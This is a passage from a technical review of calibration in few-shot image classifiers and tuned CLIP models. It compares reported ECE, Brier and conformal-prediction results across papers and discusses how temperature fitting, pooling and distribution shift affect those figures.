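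A model can also have a low ECE and still be badly calibrated in one confidence bin. On birds, the predictive version of Ke and colleagues' model has an ECE of 1.8% but a maximum calibration error of 22.3%. They note that their predictive models tend to underestimate accuracy at low confidence.

### How much a temperature changes

Temperature scaling has a large effect on these rankings. Kim and Hospedales also tested 5-way tasks on birds, but fitted a temperature before they measured the ECE:

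| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer | 12.57% | 18.43% |
| Baseline++ | 4.91% | 2.04% |
| Matching networks | 3.11% | 2.23% |
| Prototypical networks | 1.07% | 0.93% |
| MAML | 1.14% | 2.47% |
| RelationNet | 4.13% | 2.80% |
| Deep kernel transfer | 2.62% | 1.15% |
| Kim and Hospedales | 0.74% | 1.34% |

Baseline++ has an ECE of 42.1% in Snell and Zemel's test and 2.04% here, and RelationNet has 43.8% there and 2.80% here. The two tests may not have used the same networks, but the contrast suggests that these methods mainly had the wrong overall level of confidence, which one number can correct. Feature transfer is the exception, with an ECE above 18% in both tests.

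Kim and Hospedales's method, a Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation, is the best calibrated with one example per class, but prototypical networks and deep kernel transfer are better calibrated with five. The differences are small, and the standard deviation over five runs is 0.16 points for both prototypical networks and the new method.

They fitted the temperature on 3,000 tasks from the test classes and measured the ECE on another 3,000 from the same classes. The temperature is a single number, so it can't overfit much with so many queries. But fitting it on the test classes removes the shift from validation classes to novel ones, and a hospital with five new conditions has no labelled tasks from those conditions to fit it on. Ke and colleagues say they fitted theirs on the validation set. Both papers credit the same earlier protocol, so at least one of them seems to describe it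 incorrectly.

Snell and Zemel don't report fitting a temperature, so Ke and colleagues' comparison probably favours their own model. They attribute the model's improvement over the original logistic softmax to the temperature inside the likelihood, but some of the improvement may come from the temperature fitted afterwards.

The best published figures for the Bayesian methods can't be ranked against each other for the same reason:

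| Method | Data | 1-shot ECE | 5-shot ECE | Temperature fitted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-each, predictive | Birds | | 0.5% | None reported |
| Ke and colleagues, marginal | Birds | | 0.5% | Validation set |
| Kim and Hospedales | Birds | 0.74% | 1.34% | Other tasks from the test classes |
| MetaQDA, fully Bayesian | miniImageNet, larger network | 2.7% | 0.7% | Validation classes |

The one-vs-each result is the most impressive of these if it really involved no fitted temperature.

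### Pooling queries or averaging over episodes

There are two ways to compute an ECE over many episodes. One is to pool all 225,000 queries from 3,000 episodes into one set of bins. The other is to compute an ECE for each episode from its 75 queries and average the 3,000 results.

For bin $m$ of episode $e$, let $g_{em}$ be the number of right predictions minus the sum of their confidences. With $n$ queries in total and episodes of equal size,

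$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Bigl|\sum_e g_{em}\Bigr|, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{per episode}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \sum_e |g_{em}|.$$

The two versions differ only in that the pooled one takes the absolute value after summing over episodes, while the other takes it before. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the pooled version, so its value is never the larger of the two.

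Some of those errors are only noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 15 queries in each episode a confidence of 0.5, another 15 a confidence of 0.6, and so on up to 0.9. With only 15 queries in a bin, the share of correct answers usually differs from the confidence by several percentage points by chance, and the average per-episode ECE is about 8.9%. Pooling 3,000 episodes lowers the ECE to about 0.2% if the queries are independent.

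Snell and Zemel don't state whether they averaged per-episode ECE or pooled queries across episodes, but their figures almost certainly come from pooling. At 79% accuracy, chance alone would typically add a few points to a per-episode ECE, even with all 75 queries in a single bin, so an average of 0.5% would be practically impossible.

Pooling also cancels errors that matter. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an accuracy of 0.9, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.5. A classifier that reports 0.7 confidence on every query has a pooled ECE of zero, even though its confidence is off by 0.2 on every task. A hospital has one task with five particular conditions, so it doesn't benefit when underconfidence on other tasks offsets its classifier's overconfidence. This is a bigger problem for few-shot classifiers than for ordinary ones because each task produces a new classifier.

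Larger query sets would remove most of this noise. Each miniImageNet class has 600 images, so a 5-way 5-shot episode could use 2,975 queries instead of 75. The noise in the example would fall from 8.9% to about 1.4%. The bird classes have only about 59 images each, so the same kind of episode could use only around 270 queries.

An easier check, which needs no new data, is to subtract each episode's accuracy from its average confidence and measure how much the difference varies between episodes. With 75 queries per episode and an accuracy near 0.8, chance produces a standard deviation of at most about 0.05. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the standard deviation would be about 0.2, which is too large to be due to chance.

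### From miniImageNet to birds

In the transfer test, the network trains on the base classes of miniImageNet and is then tested on tasks whose classes are bird species. For every method in Ke and colleagues' table, accuracy is 5 to 12 points lower on these tasks than on novel miniImageNet classes.

Calibration unexpectedly improved for nine of the fourteen methods. The ECE of prototypical networks fell from 3.5% to 0.9%, and that of Baseline++ from 39.5% to 31.5%.

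If Baseline++ is underconfident throughout, its lower ECE on birds is less encouraging than it sounds. The ECE fell because accuracy dropped towards a confidence that was already far too low. Subtracting ECE from accuracy gives an average confidence of about 27% on miniImageNet (66.2% minus 39.5%) and 26% on birds (57.3% minus 31.5%), so accuracy fell by about nine points and confidence by about one.

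The effect of the shift is clearer in the methods that started out well calibrated. Calibration error rose from 0.8% to 2.0% for the predictive one-vs-each model and from 1.0% to 6.6% for the chaser version of Bayesian MAML. Ke and colleagues' marginal model stayed below 1% in both tests. So a moderate shift away from the base classes worsens calibration, but in most of these cases only slightly.

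The support set and the queries both consist of birds, so the queries are close to their own support examples but far from the base classes. The test therefore shows whether a classifier can handle an embedding trained on other classes, but not how it handles queries that look unlike the support set.

### Noise on both sides

The robustness test has the same limitation. Snell and Zemel add Gaussian noise, impulse noise (random extreme pixels) or blur to every support and query image in 1,000 episodes, always at the highest of five levels. This design makes sense for the medical application that motivates them, where the labelled support images come from a different hospital than the training set.

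The table gives accuracy and Brier score on 5-way 5-shot tasks. A uniform prediction has an accuracy of 20% and a Brier score of 0.800.

| Method | Birds, Gaussian noise | Birds, blur | miniImageNet, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer | 30.5% / 0.775 | 38.0% / 0.734 | 33.1% / 0.791 |
| Baseline++ | 22.6% / 0.798 | 42.6% / 0.710 | 35.9% / 0.761 |
| Matching networks | 26.7% / 0.803 | 44.4% / 0.682 | 34.4% / 0.754 |
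| Prototypical networks | 32.3% / 0.778 | 46.8% / 0.676 | 36.9% / 0.737 |
| RelationNet | 25.2% / 0.799 | 40.8% / 0.759 | 30.1% / 0.790 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 29.5% / 0.779 | 45.3% / 0.695 | 38.3% / 0.737 |
| Bayesian MAML | 22.8% / 0.905 | 42.7% / 0.697 | 30.6% / 0.808 |
| Bayesian MAML, chaser | 20.2% / 1.133 | 40.7% / 0.881 | 29.9% / 1.121 |
| Logistic softmax, marginal | 27.9% / 0.787 | 45.4% / 0.706 | 34.1% / 0.769 |
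| Logistic softmax, predictive | 31.2% / 0.772 | 48.6% / 0.690 | 39.5% / 0.737 |
| One-vs-each, marginal | 32.3% / 0.774 | 46.5% / 0.701 | 37.7% / 0.775 |
| One-vs-each, predictive | 33.0% / 0.771 | 49.4% / 0.695 | 39.0% / 0.780 |

Gaussian noise at this level destroys most of the information in the images. On birds, nine of the twelve methods beat the Brier score of a uniform prediction, but by less than 0.03, and the other three do worse. Impulse noise gives similar results. When the network is trained on miniImageNet and the noisy images show birds, RelationNet has an accuracy of 20.00% and a Brier score of 0.800, exactly what a uniform prediction would get. Such a severe test can expose gross overconfidence, but it provides little information about the classifiers that pass.

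The blur results are more useful, and they don't entirely support Snell and Zemel's claim that their approach is one of the top performers in all settings. The claim holds for accuracy, but on blurred miniImageNet their predictive one-vs-each model ranked second in accuracy and only eighth of twelve in Brier score. Reporting a constant confidence of 0.39, its accuracy, would have improved its score from 0.780 to 0.755. The same model was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, where its accuracy was 67%, so it probably scored poorly on blurred ones because its confidence didn't fall far enough. Prototypical networks were less accurate but had a better Brier score, 0.737.

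They also say that Bayesian approaches tend to be robust, but the two least robust methods in the table are Bayesian. The chaser version of Bayesian MAML was well calibrated on clean miniImageNet, with an ECE of only 1.0%, but poorly calibrated on blurred images. There, its Brier score matches that of a classifier that reports 0.82 confidence on every query but is right 30% of the time. Its actual average confidence could be somewhat lower if its confidences varied a lot.

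### Out-of-episode detection

The third test is closest to the hospital's sixth condition. It adds 75 queries from outside the episode to the usual 75, so a bird classifier also receives images of five bird species it has no examples of. Recognising that these images don't belong to any of the episode's classes is much harder than it would be with noise or house numbers.

Snell and Zemel use the highest logit as the detection score, compute an AUROC for each episode and average it over 1,000 episodes. They report that their method generally performs best across the datasets.

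A classifier can get a good result here without its confidence falling on out-of-class queries, because the highest logit isn't the confidence. Suppose every in-class query gets logits of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and every out-of-class query gets −3, −5, −5, −5 and −5. The highest logit separates the two groups perfectly, but the confidence is 0.65 for every query, so a user who sees only the confidence can't tell the groups apart.

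The comparison between methods is also slightly uneven because a prototypical network computes logits from distances, while a cosine classifier uses only angles.

Averaging AUROC over episodes can also hide shifts in scores between them. Suppose in-class queries score 10 and out-of-class queries score 8 in one episode, while the scores are 6 and 4 in another. The AUROC is 1 in each episode but 0.75 when the queries are pooled, because the out-of-class queries in the first episode score higher than the in-class queries in the second. A hospital would have to choose a new threshold for each new set of conditions, and it would need examples of out-of-class queries to do so.

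Adding the missing measurement would take little work. The test already runs the classifier on all 150 queries, so it could also report the average confidence on each group and the AUROC from using confidence as the score.

### Label shift and out-of-class inputs together

Episodes have equal numbers of queries per class, but real applications seldom do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable predictions in the wild*, study few-shot classifiers when both the class frequencies differ from those in the support set and some queries belong to none of the classes.

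There is a standard correction for the first problem. If the frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of each class. In logits, this means adding $\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ to the score of each class. With a balanced support set, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same for all classes and drops out.

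In one hospital, 60% of the patients with one of the five conditions might have condition A and 10% might have each of the other four. If the classifier gives a scan probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for each of the rest, the correction raises the probability of A to 0.72. The predicted class changes from B to A, which is justified if the scan shows one of the five conditions.

A classifier might sensibly give each class a probability of 0.2 for a scan of a sixth condition. The same correction would turn this into 60% confidence in condition A, even though the frequencies only describe patients who have one of the five conditions. The correction therefore does the most harm to the out-of-class queries that the classifier had handled well.

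Zhang and colleagues respond with Piecewise-π, which applies a cautious correction to queries with low confidence and a stronger one to queries with high confidence. They report a significantly better trade-off between risk and coverage on CIFAR and STL images, with heavily unbalanced classes and many outside inputs. Coverage is the share of queries that a classifier answers when it declines the least confident ones, and risk is its error rate on the queries it answers.

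The drawback is that ambiguous in-class queries, for which class frequencies matter most, lose part of the correction. Suppose the cautious correction has half strength and multiplies by the square root of the class frequencies. The out-of-class scan then gets a confidence of 0.38 instead of 0.60, which is better, but the ambiguous in-class scan gets 0.51 for condition A, when 0.72 was right. Confident queries change little even under the full correction, which would lower a scan with 0.95 for condition B only to 0.89.

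The method also relies on low confidence to identify out-of-class queries, so an unfamiliar scan with a confidence of 0.97 would get the strong correction. Risk and coverage, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the confidences, so an improvement doesn't show that the confidences are calibrated. Still, the combination of the two problems is realistic, and testing them separately would miss the conflict between them.

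### A direct test of distance

A direct test would plot confidence and accuracy against distance from the support set. Snell and Zemel's protocols already include most of what this test needs.

The test would leave the support set clean. It would copy each of several hundred queries per episode at several levels of corruption, starting with mild ones that leave accuracy well above chance. It would then measure each copy's distance to the nearest prototype, relative to that of a typical new query rather than a support image, since support images lie unusually close to the prototypes they helped define. Finally, it would pool queries from many episodes, bin them by this relative distance, and plot average confidence and accuracy for each bin.

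Out-of-class queries need a separate curve. Their accuracy is zero at every distance, so mixing them in would make it impossible to tell whether accuracy fell because the images were harder or because more queries had no right answer.

Measuring distance in the classifier's own embedding is risky. If the embedding doesn't capture whatever makes a query unusual, the query will appear close to the support set, and the plot will have no points at large distances. Repeating the measurement in the embedding of a different pretrained network would help reveal this problem.

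Corruption also removes information, which lowers accuracy even when a query isn't far from the support set. To separate the two effects, the program could classify the same corrupted queries twice, once with a clean support set and once with a support set corrupted in the same way. Only the queries' distance from the support images would differ between the two runs.

The plot would distinguish between classifiers that have the same pooled ECE. Suppose accuracy is 0.8 near the support set, 0.6 at a medium distance and 0.4 far away, with equally many queries at each. A classifier whose confidence is 0.6 everywhere has a pooled ECE of zero, and so does one whose confidence is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, although only the second adjusts to distance. A single temperature could correct most of the error if a classifier's confidence stayed above its accuracy by about the same amount at every distance, but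 a gap that widened with distance would need a correction that depends on the input.

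## Tests of vision-language models tuned on a few images

Tests of the image-text model CLIP partly cover a case that Snell and Zemel's noise test doesn't, in which a hospital has clean labelled scans and a new machine. One standard test tunes CLIP on ordinary photographs and evaluates it on sketches of the same things. Another tunes it on some classes and evaluates it on others.

### How CLIP classifies, and how tuning changes it

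CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. To build a classifier, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and embeds it, so adding a class requires only its name. The logit of a class is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its sentence and the image, multiplied by the scale factor of about 100 discussed earlier.

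Labelled images can still raise accuracy. CoOp (context optimization), a widely used form of prompt tuning, replaces the words in front of the class name with a few learned vectors. Training, usually on 16 images per class, adjusts these vectors to raise the probability of the right labels while both encoders stay fixed. All classes share the vectors, so tuning on some class names also changes the embeddings of all the others.

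Later methods vary this idea. CoCoOp lets the vectors depend on the image, and MaPLe also tunes the image side. KgCoOp adds a penalty when the tuned text embeddings move away from those of the handwritten sentences.

Adapters keep the text prompts fixed and change the embeddings that the encoders produce. CLIP-Adapter passes these embeddings through small extra layers and mixes the result with the originals. TaskRes learns a correction to each class's text embedding, so it doesn't help with classes that had no training images. TIP-Adapter stores the embeddings of the labelled images and uses those most similar to a query image to help predict its label.

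Tuning on 16 images per class uses 16,000 labelled images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but would use only 80 for the hospital's five conditions. Good results from tuning on ImageNet may therefore overstate how well tuning would work for the hospital.

### Three protocols

In the base-to-novel protocol, researchers split a dataset's classes into base and novel groups, tune CLIP on the base classes and test it on each group separately. When tested on the novel group, the model chooses among the novel class names. Researchers usually repeat this on 11 datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

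The second protocol tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on four variants with the same classes or a subset of them. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs similar to ImageNet's, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and toys, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified.

The third protocol adds images from outside the classes and measures how well a score separates them from the rest.

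The first two protocols test the same one of the three demands on confidence, that it should match accuracy. The correct class name is always among the options, even for a novel class or a sketch. "Novel" means new to the tuning, and CLIP's web images very likely included plenty of the cars and flowers in the novel groups. In the tests of Sharifdeen and colleagues, untuned CLIP was right on 74.3% of novel-class images and only 69.5% of base-class images. High confidence on novel classes can therefore be justified. Wang and colleagues overlook this when they motivate their correction for novel classes by writing that a model should ideally be very uncertain about images from those classes, with relatively low accuracy.

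Only the third protocol resembles the hospital's sixth condition. *LoCoOp* (2023) adapts CoOp to this protocol without using outside images. CLIP's image encoder also produces an embedding for each patch of an image, and in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, many patches show only grass. LoCoOp finds the patches that match the true class poorly and trains the model to assign equal probability to every class on them. This resembles Huang's penalty on outside images, but uses background patches instead. It seems less promising for the hospital, because a sixth lung condition would appear against the same background as the other five.

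Detection results of this kind are also weak evidence about calibration, because a score can rank images well without being close to the probability that the prediction is correct. A common score for CLIP is the highest softmax probability with the scale factor lowered from 100 to 1. With 1,000 classes, that score can't exceed $1/(1 + 999e^{-2})$, or about 0.7%.

### Overconfidence about distant names

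Wang and colleagues tested seven tuning methods on the 11 datasets. Tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones. CoOp's average ECE was 2.95% on base classes and 13.84% on novel classes. On novel textures, predictions with confidence around 0.9 were overconfident by 42 percentage points.

A single temperature can't correct both groups:

| Correction for CoOp | ECE, base classes | ECE, novel classes |
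|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 13.84% |
| Temperature fitted on base classes | 2.57% | 12.95% |
| Temperature fitted on novel classes | 13.05% | 7.56% |
| Distance-aware calibration | 2.95% | 7.00% |

The higher confidence for names far from the base classes is the opposite of distance awareness. On a dataset of car models, calibration error also rose with that distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning aligns images with text only near the base names, so confidence is unreliable for names farther away.

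Their distance-aware calibration (DAC) corrects for this in four steps:

1. Embed all the class names with the untuned model and scale the embeddings to length 1. For each novel name, compute the average distance $d_{\text{before}}$ to its five nearest base names.
2. Do the same with the tuned model to get $d_{\text{after}}$.
3. Turn each distance into a proximity, $e^{-d}$, and divide the proximity after tuning by the proximity before:

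$$\gamma = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{after}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{before}}}} = e^{\,d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}.$$

4. For each image, find the class that the tuned model predicts and multiply all the logits by that class's $\gamma$. Base classes have $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose tuning increases the average distance from 0.6 to 0.8. Then $\gamma = e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. In a 5-way task where the top logit leads each of the others by 3, the confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.74, and the predicted class stays the same. DAC has no fitted parameter, so its correction may be too large or too small, but it did slightly better on novel classes than a temperature fitted on labelled images from those classes.

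DAC bases its factor on the distance of the class name, so every image that the model assigns to a class gets the same factor, whether it is a typical example, a sketch or an out-of-class image. In one experiment, adding a distance between images reduced the error further. On the novel classes of ImageNet, CoOp's ECE fell from 10.69% to 8.08% with density-ratio calibration, which uses the distance between images, to 5.67% with DAC, and to 3.29% with both. This fits the earlier suggestion that a few-shot classifier may need more than one measure of distance.

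DAC mainly benefits CoOp. With DAC, the average ECE on novel classes fell from 5.77% to 4.61% for MaPLe, but only from 4.36% to 4.32% for KgCoOp, which already keeps the class-name embeddings near their original positions.

The later comparison by Sharifdeen and colleagues is weaker evidence about DAC than it appears. Their DAC results for CoOp match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places on all 11 datasets, but most of their uncorrected results differ. The drop from 12.45% to 7.00% therefore seems to come from comparing different training runs.

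### Wider logits under shift

Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, used the second protocol. These are their averages over the four ImageNet variants for CLIP with a transformer as its image encoder:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 57.2% | 4.78% | |
| CoOp | 58.4% | 6.61% | 4.90% |
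| TaskRes | 58.0% | 7.52% | 6.21% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.6% | 7.82% | 4.38% |

Tuning improved accuracy on the variants little or not at all, and it made calibration worse. Calibration worsened more with an older convolutional encoder, where CoOp raised ECE from 7.18% to 10.97% and CLIP-Adapter raised it by 8.3 points. With the transformer encoder, TIP-Adapter classified only 25.9% of the images correctly, less than half the rate of untuned CLIP.

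Murugesan and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to a wider logit range, the difference between the highest and lowest logits. Once the model labels a training image correctly, the usual loss can still fall if the logits spread further apart. In the tuned models, the range had grown while the length of the logit vector, the cause proposed in earlier work, had fallen. A longer vector also doesn't necessarily change the probabilities, since adding the same positive number to a set of positive logits increases the length but leaves every probability the same.

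Their most successful correction, sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS), runs the untuned model on the same image and matches its range. If $R$ is the range of the logits, this amounts to a separate temperature for each image:

$$T = \frac{R_{\text{tuned}}}{R_{\text{untuned}}}.$$

SaLS needs no labels and leaves accuracy unchanged. Murugesan and colleagues also tried two changes to training. One penalizes logits that fall outside the untuned model's range. The other, ZS-Norm, rescales the logits to that range before computing the loss, and it raised CLIP-Adapter's ECE to 12.53%. This is probably because the loss no longer depends on the logits' range before rescaling, so training does nothing to keep that range small.

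The range of the logits is a crude measure of confidence because it depends on the lowest logit, which hardly affects the softmax. Suppose the untuned model gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 0, and tuning lowers the last one to −5. The range doubles, but the confidence rises only from 0.876 to 0.881. SaLS would then halve the gaps between the logits and cut the confidence to 0.73.

### Two remedies from 2026

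Sharifdeen and colleagues change how the prompt is learned, which in their view prevents damage that a later correction can't undo. They add two terms to CoOp's loss. For each training image, let $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. The first term,

$$-\alpha\,\text{mean}(m) + \beta\,\text{variance}(m),$$

rewards large margins, to counter underconfidence on base classes, and penalises uneven ones. By itself it could make wrong answers more confident too. The second term therefore keeps the mean and the covariance of the tuned text embeddings close to those of the untuned ones. Individual names can still move, as long as the set of names keeps its centre and spread.

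Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, instead use two loss terms based on angles. One pushes each class name away from its closest neighbour, and the other penalises the squared angle between a name's tuned and untuned embeddings. To motivate the first, they show that the logits of two names an angle $\theta$ apart can differ by at most $2\tau\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\tau$ is the scale factor. At a scale of 100, the logits of names 10 degrees apart can still differ by 17, so this limit rarely restricts confidence. But actual differences also tend to shrink as names get closer, which would make the model less confident.

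The table gives accuracy and ECE on novel classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues' figures cover all 11 datasets, and Ahamed and colleagues' leave out ImageNet.

| Classifier | Margins and moments, 11 datasets | Angles, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 74.3% / 4.43% | 74.9% / 4.65% |
| CoOp | 68.3% / 12.45% | 69.3% / 12.63% |
| CoOp with remedy | 69.3% / 4.79% | 72.7% / 4.75% |
| MaPLe | 75.2% / 5.76% | 75.6% / 6.18% |
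| MaPLe with remedy | 75.1% / 4.23% | 76.1% / 4.08% |
| KgCoOp | 73.7% / 3.71% | 74.1% / 3.90% |
| KgCoOp with remedy | 73.4% / 3.33% | 74.1% / 3.72% |

Both papers appear to use the same runs for uncorrected CoOp, because Sharifdeen and colleagues' results average exactly 12.63% when ImageNet is excluded, which matches the other paper's figure. The two figures are therefore not independent evidence.

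Both remedies remove most of CoOp's calibration error, but untuned CLIP is still more accurate on novel classes and slightly better calibrated, so it is the better choice for someone who needs only those classes. Part of CoOp's overconfidence comes from its loss of accuracy. Tuning lowered accuracy on novel classes by six points, which would make the model about six points too confident even if its confidence had not changed.

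The averages also hide large errors on some datasets. With Sharifdeen and colleagues' remedy, CoOp's ECE on novel classes was still 10.6% for aircraft, 11.2% for satellite images and 9.3% for textures. Untuned CLIP had a lower ECE on all three.

Most of the improvement on novel classes comes from staying close to the untuned names. When Ahamed and colleagues added only the penalty for moving away from them to MaPLe, its ECE on novel classes fell from 6.18% to 4.28%. Pushing the names apart without that penalty raised it to 6.80%, although it improved calibration on base classes. KgCoOp, which uses a similar penalty to preserve accuracy, provides further evidence, since without any remedy it is better calibrated on novel classes than CoOp is with either remedy.

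Ahamed and colleagues report that, without their remedy, expected calibration error on novel classes rose as the number of labelled images per base class increased. They warn that the remedy may help less with a single image per class or with images very unlike the pretraining data.

Tuning doesn't always harm calibration under shift. On ImageNet variants, Ahamed and colleagues found an ECE of about 3% for CLIP tuned with MaPLe and 4% for untuned CLIP. Their remedy lowered the tuned model's ECE to 2%.

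### Restoring uncertainty after test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the images it has to classify, without labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), for example, makes 64 altered copies of an image and changes the prompt to lower the entropy of the predictions on them, which directly trains the model to be more certain.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, isolated the effect on confidence by looking at images whose predicted class stayed the same. TPT left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of ImageNet-A images. Accuracy on those images couldn't change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5 points.

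Their correction, zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC), compares the entropy of each prediction before and after adaptation. If adaptation lowered the entropy, ZAEC applies the smallest temperature that restores the original value; otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose the untuned model gives three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the adapted model gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A temperature of about 2.3 restores the entropy and lowers the top confidence to 0.64.

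The results below are averages over the four ImageNet variants. TDA stores features of earlier test images, and DPE adjusts the class prototypes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, adapted | ECE, range matched (SaLS) | ECE, entropy restored (ZAEC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 57.2% | 4.97% | | |
| TPT | 59.8% | 12.09% | 9.97% | 5.64% |
| TDA | 58.5% | 10.93% | 9.33% | 5.59% |
| DPE | 63.9% | 22.37% | 18.09% | 6.68% |

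Matching the logit range removed only a small part of the calibration error, as one would expect if the lowest logit distorts the range. Matching the entropy, which depends on all the probabilities, removed much more. Jiang and colleagues also tried restoring only part of the lost entropy on ImageNetV2 and the texture dataset, but restoring all of it gave the lowest ECE on both.

### Whether the untuned model is a sound reference

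SaLS and ZAEC both rely on the untuned model being roughly well calibrated. DAC and the 2026 training remedies do too, because they measure how far the embeddings of the class names have moved from their untuned positions.

The assumption is reasonable when untuned CLIP is well calibrated on the images in question and tuning hasn't changed its accuracy on them much. In Jiang and colleagues' test, accuracy didn't change at all on the images whose predicted class stayed the same after tuning.

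The second condition fails on base classes. On the base textures, for example, CoOp raised accuracy from 53% to 76%. On the same classes, Sharifdeen and colleagues tested the penalty for leaving the untuned range and found an accuracy of 77.3% and an ECE of 21.8%. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 55%, close to the untuned model's accuracy. Across all 11 datasets, the penalty lowered CoOp's ECE on novel classes from 12.45% to 5.20% but raised it on base classes from 6.35% to 9.27%.

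The first condition can fail as well. Untuned CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, with an ECE of 5.07%. Adaptation with DPE happened to correct this, lowering the ECE to 1.69%, but ZAEC raised it to 5.38%. Jiang and colleagues report this case themselves. Untuned CLIP had an ECE of 8.33% on ImageNet-A, and Basu and colleagues found much larger errors for some untuned medical models.

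Checking whether the untuned model's confidence is a good reference requires labelled images. The hospital could hold out some of its 80 scans at a time to estimate the tuned model's accuracy, with a standard error of about 4.5 points if that accuracy is near 80%. This is precise enough to detect a 20-point gain from tuning, which would mean the untuned confidence was far too low. A novel class has no labelled images, so the untuned model is the best available reference for it.

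Restoring untuned CLIP's entropy does not help when an image shows a sixth condition. Untuned CLIP also has to choose among the five names it receives, so this only brings back whatever confidence it had in a wrong answer.

### Sets of labels instead of one confidence

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It requires a score for how badly a label fits an image, and a calibration set of labelled images not used in training. To cover 90% of images using $n$ calibration images, it takes the $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$-th lowest score of their true labels as a threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

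The guarantee holds for any classifier, however miscalibrated, and even for small calibration sets, though 90% coverage requires at least nine images. With 25 images, the threshold is the 24th smallest score. But the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, calibration sets of this size give an average coverage of 92% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a particular hospital could easily end up with 87%.

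The choice of score affects the size of the sets. The simplest score is one minus the label's probability. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add the probabilities of all higher-ranked labels to a random fraction of the label's own probability. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 and a fraction of one half, the APS scores are 0.30, 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a set of three labels.

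The guarantee requires calibration and test images to be exchangeable, which in practice means drawn from the same distribution. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, broke this condition by calibrating on ImageNet and testing on its variants. APS kept its coverage at or near the target by returning larger sets. The simple score and a version of APS that penalises large sets often fell short of the target.

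APS can respond this way only if the classifier spreads its probability more widely on unfamiliar images. If the hospital's classifier gives 0.97 to the wrong condition, a threshold of 0.9 leaves at most that one label in the set. Conformal prediction therefore still depends on the classifier becoming less confident under shift, although its guarantee on familiar images does not.

Fillioux and colleagues also tuned CLIP on 16 images per class. With APS, the average sets were:

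| Classifier | Familiar images | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 6.98 labels | 19.22 labels |
| CoOp | 2.87 labels | 16.35 labels |
| KgCoOp | 3.11 labels | 16.68 labels |

Tuning made the sets much smaller on familiar images but only slightly smaller under shift. With the simple score, CoOp's sets on the variants were a little larger than those of untuned CLIP.

Fillioux and colleagues suggest that tuned models return small prediction sets partly because they are overconfident. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, they divided the logits of a CLIP-based classifier by 1.1. ECE fell from 2.70% to 1.63%, but the average APS set grew from 9.50 to 11.11 labels, so smaller sets aren't necessarily a sign of better calibration.

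The guarantee fails for out-of-class images, since no set of the five conditions contains a sixth. If half of the scans show something else, sets that cover 90% of the in-class scans cover only 45% of all scans. The simple score allows an empty set when every label falls below the required probability, and a hospital could send those scans to a radiologist. But a scan that the model confidently misclassifies would still get a set with one wrong label.

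## Classifiers that learn from examples in their input

Prototypical networks and tuned versions of CLIP turn the support set into stored values, such as class averages or learned vectors. In-context learning skips this step. The user puts the support set directly into the model's input, as labelled examples in a prompt or table, followed by the query. The model then predicts the query's label without changing any weights.

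A language model takes the examples as text. The input might contain four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth review without a label. The model assigns each of the two words a probability of coming next, and rescaling these to sum to one gives the class probabilities. A tabular model such as TabPFN takes the examples as a table instead. In a hospital's table, each row could be a patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. TabPFN can also classify images if each row holds the embedding of one image.

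### What counts as far from the examples

A 90-year-old patient is far from the examples in a table where everyone is between 20 and 60. Distance is harder to define for examples in a prompt. A restaurant review differs from four film reviews, but the language model was trained on many restaurant reviews and may label this one just as well, in which case its confidence should stay high. If the input is a question about tax law, neither of the two labels is correct.

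A language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, so words other than the labels can receive most of it when no label fits. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.02, "negative" 0.01 and everything else 0.97. Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1 gives "positive" a confidence of 0.67 and hides the evidence that neither label fits. That evidence may also never appear, because the examples show that every answer is one of the two labels. A model that picks up this pattern may give the labels nearly all the probability whatever the query is.

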